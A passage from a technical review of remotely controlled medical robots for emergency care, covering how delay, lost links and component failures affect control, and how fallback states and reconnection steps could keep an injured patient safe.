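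Even with velocity scaling, people scored twice as many error points as they did without delay and took two and a half times as long. If the patient is bleeding, that extra time could do more harm than the errors it prevents. Velocity scaling also applies a larger scale to faster movements. In an emergency, a specialist startled by a spurt of blood may jerk the control, so designers would need to cap the scale.

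### Choosing the scale

The best motion scale depends on the person as well as the delay. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten people with no telesurgery experience, who clicked on targets with a computer mouse at four delays from 0 to 750 ms and six scales from 0.1 to 1. Whenever there was a delay, scales of 0.4 and below reduced errors. The lowest scales also slowed people down, except at 750 ms, where people using larger scales probably lost so much time correcting overshoot that they were no faster.

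To choose a scale, the team combined speed and error in a single score:

score = (1 − *w*) × speed − *w* × error.

Speed here is adjusted for the distance between targets and their size. Error is the average miss plus the distance the pointer travelled away from the target. For each person, the team fitted a curved surface that predicts the score from the scale and the delay, then picked the scale with the highest predicted score at a given delay. Starting from other people's results made the predictions more accurate after only a few trials, so a new specialist would not have to try every combination of scale and delay.

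Choosing the weight *w* is a medical decision. Placing a needle near the heart needs a high *w*, and therefore a small scale, while clamping a torn artery needs a lower *w* because speed matters more. Lim and colleagues treated *w* as an adjustable setting and did not relate it to injury or blood loss.

They also tried scales of 0.1 to 0.4 on a real da Vinci research robot, at delays of 200 and 500 ms. Smaller scales again made people work more slowly and press less hard on the pegboard, but the force did not differ significantly between the two delays. The experiment is good evidence that a small scale makes people gentler, but weaker evidence that it undoes the harm of delay. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2021), Lim and colleagues report similar benefits from the researchers' earlier use of velocity scaling in live surgery on a pig.

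Jiang and Chua (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation*, derived the scale from the overshoot. They measured how far 20 people reached towards a target with and without delay, and divided the undelayed reach by the delayed one. For someone who reached 10 mm without delay and 12.5 mm with it, the robot's usual scale would be multiplied by 0.8. Each person had separate factors for three delays, three distances and three directions. On average, people needed no reduction at a delay of 100 ms.

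In simulation, the personal factors reduced overshoot at every delay, and most at 400 ms. On the real robot, movements became smoother and straighter, but at 250 ms people finished further from the target with assistance than without it. This may be partly because the task required less precision, as a ring only had to go over its peg and did not have to end up centred. Everyone did the unassisted trials first, so practice probably accounts for part of the improvement in both settings.

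Personal factors worked better than a group average only under some conditions. The experiment recorded about six hours of movement per person. A group average is a sensible starting point for a specialist who has never calibrated the system.

This evidence is incomplete for ultrasound because the experiments scaled only movement from place to place, not rotation. The da Vinci copies the wrist's rotation in full, and Jiang and Chua locked rotation, but an expert looking for blood beside the liver spends much of the time tilting and turning the probe. The evidence fits needle insertion better. Jiang and Chua cite earlier work in which a smaller scale reduced overshoot when people inserted a needle into soft tissue by remote control, along a single line.

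### Showing the operator a forecast

A predictive display shows the specialist where the tools should be once the commands have taken effect. A computer at the console calculates these positions and draws them over the delayed video, so the specialist sees an immediate response to each hand movement.

*Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (Richter, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a predictive display built for the da Vinci surgical robot. Ten people, three of them surgeons, used the robot to move rings with one second of added round-trip delay. The display cut their mean time from 61 to 49 seconds, compared with 30 seconds when there was no added delay. Errors did not change significantly. Everyone used the display last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, although participants had two practice runs before each recording.

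The drawn instruments faded out when the forecast and the delayed picture differed by less than about 5 mm, because even tiny mismatches confused people. The forecast therefore helped with large movements but was not shown during small, precise ones.

It also showed only the instruments. Forecasting the patient is much harder:

- Breathing has a rhythm, which makes it the easiest part. A chest that moves 5 mm each way 30 times a minute can be 10 mm from where it appears after a one-second delay. A forecast that continues the rhythm removes most of that error. But if the patient speeds up to 36 breaths a minute just after the last image, about 3 mm can remain, and a cough or a braking ambulance follows no rhythm at all.
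- Soft tissue moves when the tool touches it. How far it gives depends on its stiffness, on what holds it from underneath and on any cuts or tears, and nobody has measured these in a patient at the roadside.
- Bleeding depends on the blood pressure, the size of the hole and where the tool is pressing. A pool of blood can cover a vessel within a second, while a forecast based on the last image still shows the vessel clearly.

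That last case is the most dangerous, because the specialist could confidently clamp something that is no longer visible. A forecast should therefore look clearly different from the real video and never replace it.

Penco, Mouret and Ivaldi (2021), in *Prescient whole-body teleoperation of humanoid robots*, reversed the idea by having the robot act before the operator's command arrived. The operator then sees real video that seems almost live, because the robot made the movement earlier. The method has four steps:

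1. The operator demonstrates each task several times, and software learns the typical path and how much it varies.
2. When a new movement begins, the robot spends about a second working out which task it is.
3. The robot measures the delay in both directions and carries out the movement it expects the operator to be making when the video arrives.
4. As real commands come in, it keeps revising the forecast.

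At a delay of about 1.5 seconds, the forecast reduced the error in the robot's hand position from 3 cm to about 1 cm when it lifted a box. This error is the distance from where the hands would have been without delay. When a bottle stood in a new place, the error at the same delay was about 4 cm. The operator found the system hard to use at delays beyond two seconds. In one trial at two seconds, the robot bent its knees to pick up the box while the operator bent only their back.

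All these results came from one highly experienced operator, and an error of 1 cm is enough to miss an artery. The larger problem is that the robot cannot predict a last-second change of mind. If the specialist sees blood and decides not to advance the needle, the robot may already have advanced it. The method in its present form is therefore unsuitable for invasive treatment, though it could suit driving the robot or carrying equipment to the patient.

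### Reactions that run on the robot

A robot can react to its own sensors within milliseconds, however long the communication delay is. The simplest reaction is to yield when it meets resistance, which engineers can achieve by programming the arm to behave like a spring. Its force is then its stiffness multiplied by the distance between where the specialist told it to go and where it has stopped. If a late command tells the arm to push an ultrasound probe 20 mm beyond the point where the patient's body stops it, an arm with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre presses with 10 newtons. An arm ten times as stiff presses with 100 newtons, which could break a rib that is already cracked.

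A separate force limit can stop the arm completely, but the limit has to fit the task. A limit low enough to make an ultrasound probe safe would also stop the robot from compressing a large artery in the groin, because compression can take much of a rescuer's body weight.

To set a forbidden zone, the specialist marks a region such as the heart, and the robot blocks any command that would move the tool into it. The zone has to move with the patient, and it is only as accurate as the scan used to define it. If a collapsed lung has pushed the heart sideways, a zone copied from an anatomy atlas would protect the wrong place.

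With motion compensation, the robot measures how the body is moving and adds that movement to the tool's, so the specialist steers relative to the skin. If the chest moves 5 mm each way 30 times a minute, the gap between its real and apparent positions can reach 7 mm at a delay of 500 ms. A sensor and controller on the robot that respond in 20 ms reduce this to about 0.3 mm. The image on the screen needs the same correction, or the specialist will see the chest rising and try to follow it, adding a second, late correction. Tracking the skin does not measure exactly how the lung or liver is moving underneath.

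*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes a remotely driven vehicle whose operator had full control in ordinary conditions, but whose onboard system changed or overrode commands that would have caused a collision or rollover.

If the robot stops at its force limit, the specialist may keep pushing because they are still watching an older picture. When the robot resumes, it may carry out all those commands in one jump. It should discard them and wait for the specialist to re-engage the control from the tool's actual position.

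### Why delayed force feedback can become unstable

Some consoles push back on the specialist's hand when the robot touches something. Without delay, this helps the specialist judge how hard the robot is pressing. With delay, the push arrives after the hand has moved further in. It forces the hand back, the robot withdraws late, the push disappears, and the hand moves in again. This cycle can make the system shake even if the specialist is trying to hold still.

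The delay has this effect because it lets the motors feed energy into the movement. Suppose the hand moves a distance *A* either side of its middle position, *f* times a second, while the robot presses on tissue of stiffness *k*. If the returning force arrives a time *D* late, then in each cycle the hand receives

*E* = π*kA*² sin(2π*fD*)

more energy than it put in, as long as *D* is less than half a cycle. The arm muscles and friction absorb some of it. If they cannot absorb it all, the swings grow. A rib is much stiffer than a belly, so a robot that is steady on the abdomen may start shaking when it touches the chest. Darvish and colleagues note that even a round trip of about 100 ms can make such a system unstable.

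Passivity methods prevent this by making sure the link never gives out more energy than it has taken in. One way is to stop sending speed *v* and force *F* separately and send two mixtures of them, called wave variables:

*u* = (*bv* + *F*)/√(2*b*) and *q* = (*bv* − *F*)/√(2*b*),

where *b* is a constant that the designer chooses. The power entering the link is then (*u*² − *q*²)/2. One mixture travels to the robot and the other comes back, and delaying them by a constant time only stores energy for a while. A delay that keeps changing can add energy again, so the designer must either hold messages back until they all have the same, longer delay or deliberately absorb energy.

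Wave variables make force feedback less realistic. Bone can feel softer than it is, and moving through air can feel sluggish. Richter and colleagues cite experiments in which wave variables made tasks slower, and conclude that working without force feedback can often be better. A simple alternative is to show the force as a coloured bar on the screen. The bar cannot push the operator's hand, so it cannot start the shaking that delayed force feedback can cause.

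A space-robotics experiment gives stronger evidence for keeping force feedback. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2024), an operator used a robotic arm to pick up a metal block and fit it into a slot with a tolerance of 2 mm. Without force feedback or delay, the operator fitted the block in 40% of 20 attempts. With force feedback, the success rate was 90% without delay, 90% with a round-trip delay of one second, and 65% with a delay of two seconds. The operator picked up the block in 95% of attempts at every delay, so the longer delay affected only the fitting.

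The fall from 90% to 65% is uncertain, because it was from 18 successes to 13, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. One experienced operator made all the attempts. The design also helped to keep the system stable, because the arm yielded on contact and the console reduced forces of tens of newtons to a few. The target was a metal slot, which doesn't move with breathing, bleed or tear as living tissue can. The result is a reason to test gentle force feedback for a needle or a pressure pad, but a one-second delay that was acceptable for a block could be far too long for either.

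### Approving a step and letting the robot do it

Pagliara and colleagues' robot made its long movements by itself, along paths the operator had checked on a screen, and the operator steered only when it had to grip or fit the block. Control can also pass to the robot gradually. In a formula that Darvish and colleagues give, the robot combines the operator's command *c* with its own proposal *r*:

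command = (1 − *α*)*c* + *αr*, with *α* = max(0, 1 − *g*/*G*).

Here *g* is the tool's distance from the goal the robot predicts the specialist intends, and *G* is the distance at which the robot starts to help. The robot takes more control as the tool nears that goal. This is dangerous when two possible goals lie close together. If two vessels are 8 mm apart and *G* is 20 mm, the robot already has 80% of the control when the tool is halfway between them and the specialist's choice is still unclear. If the robot picks the wrong vessel and the delay is long, the specialist sees the mistake only after the tool has moved further towards it.

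More recent systems learn when to help the operator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (2026) describes earlier work that adjusts the balance of control between operator and software according to the delay and the software's confidence. The paper's own system combines learned assistance with priority for the robot's messages on a live 5G network. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) is closer to surgery and reports tests on an artificial wound, but with a delay of only 50 ms.

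Under supervisory control, the specialist marks a target or approves a plan, and the robot carries it out using its own sensors. The specialist then waits out the delay once per decision instead of once per movement. If placing a needle takes 20 small corrections and the delay is 600 ms, a specialist who waits after each one spends 12 seconds waiting. Approving a plan instead reduces the wait to about 0.6 seconds.

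Supervisory control also needs little bandwidth. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster robots, one link ran continuously at only 9,600 bits per second, while a much faster one repeatedly cut out. Darvish and colleagues report that most teams chose high-level commands and did not use force feedback.

In surgery, one approach is to let the surgeon demonstrate a step on a simulated patient, which responds immediately. Software recognizes the step, and the distant robot performs it. *ASAP*, a semi-autonomous system for telesurgery during communication delays, works roughly this way. The surgeon feels no delay, but the simulation may no longer match the patient.

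Lim and colleagues consider supervisory control unsuitable for surgery because tissue is too unpredictable, and Richter and colleagues think it is practical only in structured surroundings. These are fair objections to automating a whole operation, but they apply less to relieving a tension pneumothorax, where the needle follows one short, straight path through the chest wall. The iMEDCAP system has done something similar, though only on a dummy.

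A supervised step can fail because the patient has changed since the specialist approved the plan, so approvals should expire. For a chest needle, an approval might hold for ten seconds, and only while the entry point stays within 3 mm of the mark and the measured chest wall thickness stays within 2 mm of the approved value. If either condition fails, the robot should withdraw, if that is safe, and request approval again.

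The specialist's stop button is also too slow to be the main protection. With a total delay of 600 ms and a reaction time of 250 ms, a needle moving at 4 mm per second travels another 3.4 mm before it stops. The robot itself has to detect when to stop, from the needle's depth, the force on it or escaping air. Splitting the task into short steps, with a pause before the dangerous step of entering the chest, gives the specialist a chance to object.

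### Choosing a method for each task

The choice of control method depends on whether the delay is below the level at which direct steering must stop, and whether the robot can follow the target with its own sensors. A target is predictable enough if it moves less than the task allows before the robot can respond. The chest wall of a patient on a ventilator probably meets this test, but a torn vessel under a pool of blood does not.

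These rules follow from the experiments and calculations above, and a service would have to test them on its own robot.

| Task | Delay below the stop level | Longer delay, robot can follow the target | Longer delay, robot cannot follow the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an ultrasound probe | Specialist steers; smaller scale above 300 ms; robot limits the force | Specialist marks an area; robot sweeps across it and sends the images | Scene clinician moves the probe, following spoken instructions |
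| Inserting a needle into the chest | Specialist steers at a small scale, with the needle guide resting on the chest | Specialist approves the point, angle and depth; robot inserts and stops by itself | No robotic insertion until the patient is still enough to track |
| Pressing or clamping a vessel | Specialist steers; robot limits the force | Specialist marks the vessel; robot places the clamp and checks whether the bleeding slows | Robot presses a broad pad over an area the specialist has marked; no clamping |
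| Infusing blood or drugs | Specialist sets the target and limits; controller at the patient adjusts the rate | The same, since the controller does not wait for the link | If the patient responds unpredictably, a fixed rate with a low maximum; specialist approves each change |

For infusion, "following the target" means that the patient's blood pressure responds to the dose roughly as the controller expects.

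A pad is better than a clamp for hidden bleeding because it can be a centimetre or two off and still press on the vessel, while a clamp that far off may crush a nerve.

The delay can also change during a task. The robot should change the scale only when the tool is clear of the patient or the specialist has disengaged the control. Otherwise, the same hand movement would suddenly move the needle by a different amount.

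## What the robot does when the link or a part fails

The control methods described so far all assume that messages keep arriving, even if late. A lost link is an interruption long enough that the robot must stop relying on remote commands. The robot then enters a fallback state, which is whatever it does by itself when nobody can control it or when it can no longer sense what it needs. Most machines stop, which can be the wrong response in the middle of a treatment.

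### Detecting a lost link

A robot can detect a failed link only from a gap in the messages it receives. The console therefore sends messages at regular intervals, even when the specialist's hand is still, and each one restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost. The console in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) sent a message 200 times a second, so a gap of 20 ms would mean that three messages were missing or late.

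If the link fails and no timer stops the robot, it can keep carrying out its last command. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that did this after going out of range just before the command to stop arrived. The team then put a one-second timer on the motor controller, which cut the motors whatever the last command had been. A slow timer is not much better than none. In *A Novel Platform for Internet-based Mobile Robot Systems* (2016), Duong, Hoang and colleagues disconnected a robot they were driving over a 3G phone network, and it drove on for five seconds before it detected the loss. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would have covered 7.5 metres.

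Surgical tools move more slowly, but the margins for error are smaller. A tool moving at 20 mm per second with a 200 ms timeout travels 4 mm before braking begins. If the brakes slow it by 200 mm/s each second, it travels another 20²/(2 × 200) = 1 mm before stopping. A 50 ms timeout would reduce the distance travelled before braking to 1 mm.

Jitter can trigger a short timeout even when the link is working. With a 50 ms timeout, the link looks lost if one message takes 60 ms longer to arrive than the message before it. In *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, Terra, Araujo and colleagues (2026) report a median jitter of 6.8 ms on a wired hospital network and 30.8 ms on a private 5G network. A 50 ms timeout that works well on the wired network could therefore cause repeated stops on the 5G network.

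Lost messages have the same effect. Suppose a link loses 1% of messages at random, and the robot stops when three in a row are missing. At 200 messages a second, a 40-minute mission involves 480,000 messages, so the robot would stop for nothing about 480,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.5 times. Real losses come in bursts, which would make false stops more frequent. Engineers should therefore choose the timeout from the gaps that they recorded on the real routes. The log in this example is invented, and each stop costs ten seconds of checks before steering resumes:

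| Timeout | Travel before braking, at 20 mm/s | Longer gaps in a 40-minute drive | Time lost to stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1 mm | 60 | 10 minutes |
| 100 ms | 2 mm | 12 | 2 minutes |
| 200 ms | 4 mm | 3 | 30 seconds |
| 500 ms | 10 mm | 1 | 10 seconds |

The first row is unsuitable for a patient who is bleeding, and the last is unsuitable for a needle near the lung. Moving the tool more slowly helps in both cases. At 4 mm per second, a 200 ms timeout allows only 0.8 mm of travel. The robot can also start slowing down before it declares the link lost. If it keeps its speed for 50 ms and then slows evenly to a halt over the next 150 ms, it travels 2.5 mm instead of 5 mm, and a gap of 60 ms hardly affects the work.

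*Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) shows how often a working link can trigger a timeout, using a humanoid robot at the finals of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remote-controlled robots. The robot's arms paused whenever commands were more than 100 ms late and restarted automatically once commands resumed. After the qualifying day, the team sent the arm commands over two channels at once.

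The messages have to travel all the way from the console to the motor controller, because a link can break inside the operating room. RAVEN II, a research robot for telesurgery, adds a check within the robot. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes how the robot's control software continuously signals a separate safety processor. If the software crashes, or detects a dangerous motor command and deliberately stops signalling, the processor puts the robot into its emergency stop.

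### How often robots and links have failed

The largest set of failure data comes from ordinary robotic surgery, where the surgeon is in the same room as the patient. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The data are old, but *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, calls them the most comprehensive available.

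Three of the categories matter most for a fallback plan. The percentages in each row can overlap because a team may have restarted the robot and then given up on it.

| Failure | Reports | Team restarted the robot | Team switched to another method | Team postponed the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| Instrument moved without a command, or did not work | 1,078 | 3% | 9% | 2% |

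System errors occur when the robot's own safety checks find a problem that the robot cannot correct. In these cases the robot responded as designed, and people usually had to finish the operation without it. The third category was less disruptive but included 52 injuries and two deaths.

The reports to the FDA amount to 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations. Hospitals that published their own records averaged 3 per 100, so the FDA probably never hears of most malfunctions. The same hospitals abandoned the robot because of a failure in an average of 0.9% of operations (range 0.1% to 2.7%). At a roadside, abandoning the robot may mean abandoning the treatment. The failure rate there could be lower, because placing a needle takes minutes rather than hours, or higher, because of vibration, dirt and cold.

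Newer robots also break down during surgery. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 adverse events in FDA reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, and 304 of them were hardware failures during the operation. These counts don't give a failure rate without the number of operations.

Records of telesurgery are much smaller. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations between two hospitals in São Paulo. Near the end of a prostate removal, a cable came loose beside the patient and disconnected the console from the robot. The network was still working, so a monitor that checked only the network would have shown no fault. The surgeon at the bedside took over and finished the last part of the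 operation, which took about ten minutes. In another operation, the mains power failed briefly, and a backup supply kept the robot running.

None of the 32 remote operations in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* had to switch to local control. In the local group, the replacement for the crushed cable took two days to arrive, which is a good reason to carry spare cables in an ambulance. Adding the five Brazilian operations to the 32 remote ones gives one loss of remote control in 37 operations, which are too few to give a useful rate. Terra and colleagues worked at the same two Brazilian hospitals and report two operations without an interruption, but one of their patients appears to be among the five. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* also reports no network failures.

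All these links ran between prepared, stationary sites. Links to moving vehicles have performed far worse, as the dropped ambulance video calls in Brussels showed. A second link reduces such losses. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* reports that surgeons noticed no problem during any of 175 switches between two fixed lines. But a second network would not have helped with the loose cable in São Paulo.

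### What still works after each failure

A robot may lose its link while everything else on it works, or lose power while the connection is still good. Engineers should plan for each kind of failure separately, because each rules out different fallback states.

| What fails | What remains possible | What is no longer safe or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Robot can measure force and depth, hold still, withdraw or finish a step | Specialist cannot see, steer or stop anything |
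| Video only | Specialist can read force, depth and vital signs, and order a stop | Steering |
| Force sensor | Specialist can see; robot can hold a position or withdraw | Holding a constant force; stopping at a force limit |
| Power | Brakes, springs and ratchets keep working | Any powered movement, measurement or message |
| Robot's estimate of its own position | Robot can lock its joints or give way when pushed | Withdrawing along a planned path; avoiding forbidden zones; finishing a step |

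**Loss of video** is easy to miss because the commands still arrive on time and the robot's timer never runs out. The robot would keep following a specialist who is looking at a frozen picture. The console needs a second timer for the age of the picture, and should stop sending steering commands when that timer runs out. It should keep sending the regular signal so the specialist can still choose between holding and withdrawing.

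When the robot **loses power**, its mechanical parts alone determine what it does. Many robot arms have brakes that close when the current stops, so the arm freezes. This keeps a heavy arm from falling on the patient, but a needle in a moving chest should not be held still. The needle holder therefore needs a catch that someone can open by hand or that opens by itself when the power fails. A battery in the robot is even better if it lasts long enough for the robot to reach a state that needs no power.

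**Loss of the position estimate** may be the hardest failure to detect, because the robot keeps moving smoothly, but to the wrong places. The humanoid that operated on pigs made such errors because its base drifted. In an ambulance, the patient can slide on the stretcher while every joint sensor reads correctly. A robot that has lost its position estimate shouldn't try to pull a needle out along its original path, since that path may no longer line up with the hole in the skin.

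The robot's software can also be in its stopped state while the safety processor still has the brakes off. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues list this mismatch among RAVEN II's hazards, and the software and safety processor compare states every millisecond for this reason.

### Choosing a fallback state

There are seven basic things that a robot can do when it loses control or information:

- Freeze: the robot holds its position.
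- Hold a constant force: it moves as the tissue moves, to keep the pressure the same.
- Yield: it supports its own weight but gives way when someone or something pushes it.
- Withdraw: it moves the tool away from the patient.
- Finish the current step: it completes the short movement that the specialist has approved, then stops.
- Continue autonomously: it carries on with the treatment, including later steps.
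- Release: it unlocks so that a person can move the arm or detach the tool.

Hospital telesurgery combines a backup link with a surgeon at the patient's side. In *The Realization of a Remote Robotic Breast Surgery*, the plan was to switch from 5G to a fibre line, pause at once if both failed, and have that surgeon take over. Pausing is a good fallback there because it only has to last for seconds. In prehospital care, the robot may have to stay in its fallback state until the patient reaches help, and the best state depends on the task.

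| Fallback state | Ultrasound probe | Needle in the chest | Clamp or pad on a vessel | Infusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Patient may move against it | Dangerous, because the chest moves against the tip | Good for a clamp; a pad loses pressure as tissue settles | Rate stays the same; safe until the patient changes |
| Constant force | Little benefit | Dangerous, because the needle advances when resistance falls | Best for a pad | Does not apply |
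| Yield | Safe | Better than freezing | Dangerous, because bleeding restarts | Does not apply |
| Withdraw | Best | Best before the tip enters the chest; afterwards air may build up again | Dangerous | Stopping saline is tolerable for a while; stopping a drug that supports blood pressure is not |
| Finish the step | Safe, but of little use without a viewer | Best once air is escaping | Best while a clamp is closing | Safe if the rest of the approved dose is small |
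| Continue autonomously | Possible at low risk | Only under standing orders | Only under standing orders | Best while the measurements are reliable |
| Release | Safe | Only if someone can secure the needle | Only once someone has taken over the pressure | Scene clinician sets the pump by hand |

No response in the table is safe in every case. Withdrawing is right for a probe, but if the robot is pressing on a wound, withdrawing removes the pressure and bleeding can resume. Freezing keeps a clamp shut, but it can be unsafe for a needle in a moving chest. If the chest moves 5 mm each way 30 times a minute, a needle held still in space slides back and forth by as much as 10 mm in the tissue with every breath.

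The best state for the robot to go to after a failure can change within one task. A chest needle usually carries a soft tube that stays in the chest when the needle is pulled out. Until the tip has entered the chest, the robot can withdraw the needle. Once air is escaping, it should slide the tube into place, pull out the needle and let go of the tube, so that the tube can move with the patient. The robot has to do this with its own sensors, so it should not start inserting the needle if the sensor that detects escaping air is faulty.

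Different parts of a robot may also need different failure states. A clamp should stay locked on the vessel, but the arm carrying it should yield, or the vessel may tear if the patient rolls over. A pad needs a motor or a spring behind it to maintain pressure as the tissue settles. If a pad frozen in place presses with 60 newtons on tissue with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, it loses 20 newtons, a third of its force, when the tissue settles by 4 mm.

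It is technically possible for a robot to continue simple movements autonomously. In a laboratory test in *Prompt2Auto* (2025), a robot arm detected that its operator could no longer control it and completed the movement already under way. However, the specialist's approval may have expired by the time the robot continues, and a step that involves a new medical decision needs standing orders.

Research on remote driving suggests that a fallback state that looks safe can be dangerous. Many remotely driven cars brake to a halt as soon as they lose the link. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this from about 186,000 starting scenes based on real urban traffic and found high rates of collision with the car behind. They present this as evidence that the danger is plausible, not as an estimate of how often such crashes would happen. They also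 describe a precaution from other researchers, in which the remote driver always keeps enough road clear for the car to stop in. The medical equivalent would be to start a step only if losing the link at any moment during it would still leave the patient in a survivable state.

Uncrewed aircraft have more developed procedures for a lost link. The crew load a lost-link plan before take-off. The aircraft may keep to its route or circle for a set time in case the link returns, then fly to an agreed place and land. In the United States, it can also broadcast transponder code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know what has happened. A medical robot can copy most of this by following a plan fixed in advance, waiting for a limited time, and clearly signalling to the people nearby.

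The comparison with aircraft fails at the last step. An aircraft can return to base, where nothing gets worse, but a treatment may have no such neutral state. If a patient has a torn artery, both letting go and holding on do harm. The aircraft's crew also know roughly how long its fuel will last, while how long a patient can last is much less certain.

### How long the patient can wait

Tolerance time is how long a patient can be left in a given fallback state before harm becomes likely. Nobody seems to have measured it for robots treating patients, so a service has to work it out from what doctors know about each injury. When harm builds up steadily,

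tolerance time = (harm the patient can bear − harm already done) ÷ rate of harm.

Suppose a pad slips off a wound after the patient has lost 1,000 mL of blood, and the service's doctors have set the limit for blood loss at 2,000 mL. If the wound bleeds at 250 mL a minute, the tolerance time is four minutes, and at 500 mL a minute it is two. The service should plan for the faster bleeding, because the average tolerance time would be too long for about half the patients.

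If a clamp freezes on a limb artery, there is much more time, but the limb is usually at serious risk in under two hours, as with a tourniquet. That time is counted from when the clamp closes, not from when the link fails, so if the clamp has already been on for 50 minutes, at most 70 minutes remain.

Some harm does not build up steadily. Imagine a drug that keeps the average blood pressure at 75 mmHg in a patient who would otherwise be at 50, and a service that considers anything below 60 dangerous. The drug contributes 25 mmHg and the patient needs at least 10 of them. If its effect halves every 2.5 minutes after the pump stops, the tolerance time is

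2.5 × log₂(25/10) ≈ 3.3 minutes.

The tolerance time is useful only when compared with the time needed to rescue the patient, which includes detecting the failure, trying to reconnect, getting a person to the patient and letting that person take over. With a paramedic in the ambulance, the total might be 30 seconds, and almost any state in the table would do for that long. If the robot is alone and the nearest medic is 40 minutes away, a state with a tolerance time of four minutes is not a fallback. The service should then start treatment only if the robot can hold or finish it by itself.

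The state may also have to change the longer the failure lasts. A robot vehicle could hold pressure and wait two minutes for the link, then start driving towards the nearest medic while keeping the pressure on. Loosening the pad after an hour to save the leg could kill the patient, so a machine should not do it without standing orders that cover exactly that case.

### Reconnecting

The return of the link is also dangerous. During a three-second outage, a specialist may move a hand 60 mm while trying to get a response. If the robot scales hand movements by 0.2, its new target is 12 mm from the tool's current position, and the tool will jump there if the robot follows the command immediately. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues list such jumps, caused by a large distance between the commanded and actual positions, among RAVEN II's hazards.

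The robot can avoid the jump by catching up gradually. In *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication* (Wang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024), eight engineering students moved pegs with a da Vinci robot while the link failed for about 0.8 seconds in every four. In one condition, the hand controls locked during each outage. In the other, the students kept working with simulated instruments drawn over the frozen picture, and the robot then replayed their stored movements at double speed. The mean time was 179 seconds with locked controls and 137 seconds with the replay, although two of the eight students barely benefited.

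The outages took up 20% of the time, but the saving was 23%. The team suggests that locking the controls also broke the students' rhythm, so they needed a moment to recover after each outage. If so, a timeout that causes many false stops wastes more time than the stops themselves last.

Replay is still a poor choice for an injured patient. New commands keep arriving during the replay, so at double speed the robot takes as long to catch up as the outage lasted. Until then, it repeats movements that the specialist made while looking at an old picture. Unlike the pegs, a patient may have rolled over or started bleeding since. Wang, Barragan and colleagues designed the method for short outages and fairly static scenes. It is safer to discard everything the specialist did during the outage, as after a stop at the force limit.

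Automatic restarts need similar caution. At the XPRIZE finals, the humanoid hit the edge of a stone box hard enough to disable its left arm, which could not restart while it was pressing on the box. The operator lowered the robot's body to relieve the pressure so the arm could restart. A robot pressing on an artery must be able to restart without releasing the pressure.

A very short gap that ends before the robot has entered its fallback state needs no ceremony. After that, the two ends should go through these steps:

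1. The robot stays in its fallback state until the delay has been below the warning level for about ten seconds.
2. It deletes all old commands.
3. The console shows a fresh picture, the force and depth readings, how long the link was down and what the robot did in the meantime.
4. The console's motors turn the hand control until it matches the angle of the tool. Software then takes the current position of the hand, *h*₀, as the new starting point, so that the target becomes *x*₀ + *s*(*h* − *h*₀), where *x*₀ is the tool's position and *s* the scale. At the moment of re-engagement *h* equals *h*₀, and the tool does not move.
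5. The specialist checks that the tool is where the picture shows it and says what will happen next. Anyone at the scene confirms that their hands are clear.
6. The specialist presses a pedal to take control, and the robot limits speed and force for the first few seconds.

The speed limit can make the robot lag behind the operator's hand. *TeleHairing* (2026), a study of remote-controlled haircutting, found the largest errors near the end of the movement, when the operator pulled away quickly and the robot could not keep up. A specialist alarmed by what the new picture shows may well pull away the same way. If the hand gets too far ahead of the tool, the robot should disengage again instead of letting the gap build up.

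If somebody at the scene takes over during an outage, the specialist should regain control only once both of them have agreed to the handover, not automatically when the link returns.

### A fallback plan to fill in

Each step of a treatment needs its own failure plan, because the right fallback can change when a needle enters the chest or a clamp closes. The example covers a robot already pressing a pad on a bleeding artery in the groin, in an ambulance with one paramedic. Its values are illustrative, and a service would have to replace them with tested ones.

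| Line to fill in | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Task and step | Pad on the groin artery; bleeding under control |
| 2. Harm if the robot lets go | Heavy bleeding within seconds |
| 3. Harm if it holds on | Leg without enough blood |
| 4. Timeout, and travel before braking | 200 ms; up to 4 mm if the pad is being moved at 20 mm/s |
| 5. If the link fails | Hold constant force; keep trying both links |
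| 6. If only the video fails | Hold constant force; specialist may order changes in force but may not move the pad |
| 7. If the force sensor fails | Lock the motor; a spring behind the pad keeps up the pressure; paramedic checks for bleeding |
| 8. If the power fails | Battery for 60 minutes, then spring and brakes |
| 9. If the position estimate fails | Lock the arm, keep the spring pressing and stop the ambulance if it is safe to do so |
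| 10. Tolerance time while holding | 60 minutes from when the pressure began |
| 11. Tolerance time if the pad slips | 2 minutes |
| 12. Longest time until someone can take over | 30 seconds |
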